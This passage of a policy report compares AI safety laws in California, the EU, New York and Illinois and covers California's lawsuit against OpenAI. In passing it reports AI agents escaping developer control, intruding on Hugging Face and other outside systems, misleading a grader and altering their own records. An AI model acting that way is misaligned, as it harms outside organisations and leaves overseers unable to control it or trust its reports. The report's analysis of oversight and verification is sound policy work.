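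An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. Sixteen days later, Wijk and colleagues published their findings about agents that tried to mislead a grader and altered parts of their own records. Those findings strengthen the case that the agents were deceptive, but they do not settle whether the intrusion demonstrated a higher catastrophic risk. A developer has to decide that within 15 days, often before anyone has investigated properly.

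A mandatory report might not have revealed much anyway. It has to include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's voluntary report covered how the model escaped, whether there were earlier warnings and how long the company took to notice, none of which a mandatory report has to include.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing that month that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

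In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed xAI's missed deadline, publicly alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project argued that under OpenAI's framework that rating required safeguards against misalignment, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

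Outsiders could make this accusation because the framework and the system card were both public. The disagreement was about what OpenAI's own framework meant, which is a weakness of holding companies to their own promises. It is harder to show that a company broke a vague framework, and SB 53 gives companies little reason to write a precise one.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. It has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

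A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that do not sign must still obey the AI Act but can show this in another way.

Under the Code, a developer sends the AI Office a model report before releasing a model with systemic risk. The report describes the model, the developer's tests and safeguards, and why the developer considers the risk acceptable. Developers must also arrange outside evaluations, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the AI Office may learn a lot that the public does not.

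The Code's incident rules are also tighter. Developers must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days, even if nobody was hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would more clearly qualify under the Code than under California's rules, at least if it involved a model offered in Europe.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
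| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Developers of general-purpose models; stricter duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| What they publish | Safety framework and transparency reports | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of frameworks and model reports where necessary |
| What only an authority sees | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments | Full frameworks, model reports and incident reports; technical documents on request |
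| Who can verify it | The attorney general can investigate and sue; no routine inspections or audits | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models, with the help of outside experts |
| Cost of a false statement | Up to $1 million per violation | For misleading the Commission when it requests information, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. They let it access a model through an interface or, if necessary, through the source code, so the Commission's experts could repeat a developer's test on the original model instead of building a similar one. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

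The two sets of rules penalize false statements made to different audiences. California's ban protects anyone who reads a developer's statements about catastrophic risk. The European fine for misleading information applies to a developer's answers to requests from the Commission. European officials could therefore have accurate information while the public reads a more favorable account. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, so American authorities might eventually learn about American companies from the EU.

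### Laws in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish their safety precautions and report incidents, but gives them 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline applies only to events that meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena report that New York and Illinois use exactly the same definition as California, so an intrusion that falls outside one of these laws probably falls outside all three.

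Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company follows its framework without waiting for a leak or an attack. How much readers can rely on the audit will depend on what the auditor is allowed to see. At the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors still rely heavily on the company's own information.

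### California's rules for auditors

An early version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators later removed the requirement, according to another analysis published by the California Legislature. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said in February 2026 that audits might return under the next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

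In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that prepare for audits. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations", which can assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency. Bauer-Kahan pointed out that evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026). Public standards would help customers tell rigorous auditors from lenient ones, but a developer could still choose not to be audited.

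On 18 November, Newsom's advisers recommended changing that. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing during training, development and use, and expand incident reporting. It could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Most of these recommendations would presumably need new legislation.

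### A federal promise and a federal inquiry

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee this work. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The promise of an auditor is more specific than any promise about outside checks in the 2023 commitments. Outsiders can see whether each company appoints one.

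The next day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The commission enforces consumer protection law. It can compel companies to produce documents and can take action over deceptive claims, including safety claims unrelated to catastrophes. The investigation is not evidence that any of the companies broke the law.

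### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the nuisance law, the state argues that OpenAI's testing endangered the wider public.

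The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", in the complaint's words. It alleges that OpenAI instead knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI has conceded that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response, but not that it knowingly took an unacceptable risk or deceived anyone. The state would have to prove what OpenAI told the public and what its staff knew at the time.

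The complaint conflicts with OpenAI's published account on one detail. According to the state, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI wrote in August that it began investigating after an alert in its own systems on 19 July. Its internal records should show which version is right, and a court can order it to produce them.

Bonta called the intrusion "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. These were not 80 confirmed attacks on other organisations. Some may have been minor, and the public cannot tell how OpenAI decided what to count.

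The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If this is true, even a state with the power to demand documents had learned little beyond what OpenAI had already made public.

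OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for reporting misalignment, and said the company would continue to work with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). His point about other developers is fair, as models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, according to Mission Local. But it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

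The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, though courts can count violations in other ways. The state's other demands could cost OpenAI far more. The state wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a judge to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models.

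### Whether a duty to publish is enough

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The attorney general has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. Suppose a developer publishes a framework promising to test every model for help with biological weapons, then skips the test for one model and reports a reassuring result. It has broken the law by ignoring its framework and by lying about it, but its documents look the same as those of a developer that ran the test.

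The size of the fine matters less than the chance of being caught. If a company thought it had a one in 20 chance of paying a $1 million fine, the expected cost would be $50,000, probably less than the cost of delaying a major release by a day. The risk of other lawsuits and damage to its reputation make the deterrent stronger, but it still depends on someone finding out.

METR could reveal that the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was more definite than the private one only because Anthropic had voluntarily shown it both. Under SB 53, the attorney general could have asked questions if he had been suspicious, but nothing in the public report gave him a reason to be. Anthropic might also have had a good defence, since the published wording agreed with its central estimate.

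Some people think a ban on misleading statements could make companies less open. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* suggests that the safest way to avoid breaking the ban is to stay quiet about catastrophic risk. Large developers cannot stay completely silent, because they have to publish summaries of their assessments, but they could stop giving the candid interviews and publishing the detailed blog posts that have taught outsiders a good deal. The exception for honest, reasonable statements should make this less likely.

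Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with assessments. A company that has to report only on the assessments it carries out, with no minimum standard, has a reason to do fewer or less thorough ones. SB 53 partly avoids this by requiring large developers to describe how they assess risks from internal use and then follow that description, although they write it themselves.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes a serious argument that a law limited to transparency leaves companies room to experiment while giving the state information about risks as they emerge. Detailed testing rules could indeed have become outdated. OpenAI could withdraw its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro when the test proved faulty, but a law requiring the test would have taken much longer to change.

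Cost and a shortage of qualified auditors are also concerns. METR needed 11 weeks to investigate a few related questions at Anthropic. If every large developer had to commission a full audit at once, they would compete for a handful of experienced organisations, and some audits would probably be superficial. Illinois's two-year wait may help, as would gradually expanding what auditors examine. To keep reporting costs down, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies send a brief notice during an incident and a full account later.

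These arguments are stronger against fixed rules on how to test a model than against checking what a developer has published. A state auditor could check whether a company ran the biology test it described, on the model version it named and with the result it reported, without having to decide which test is best. In California, the auditor could start by comparing the public documents with the unredacted versions that developers already have to keep.
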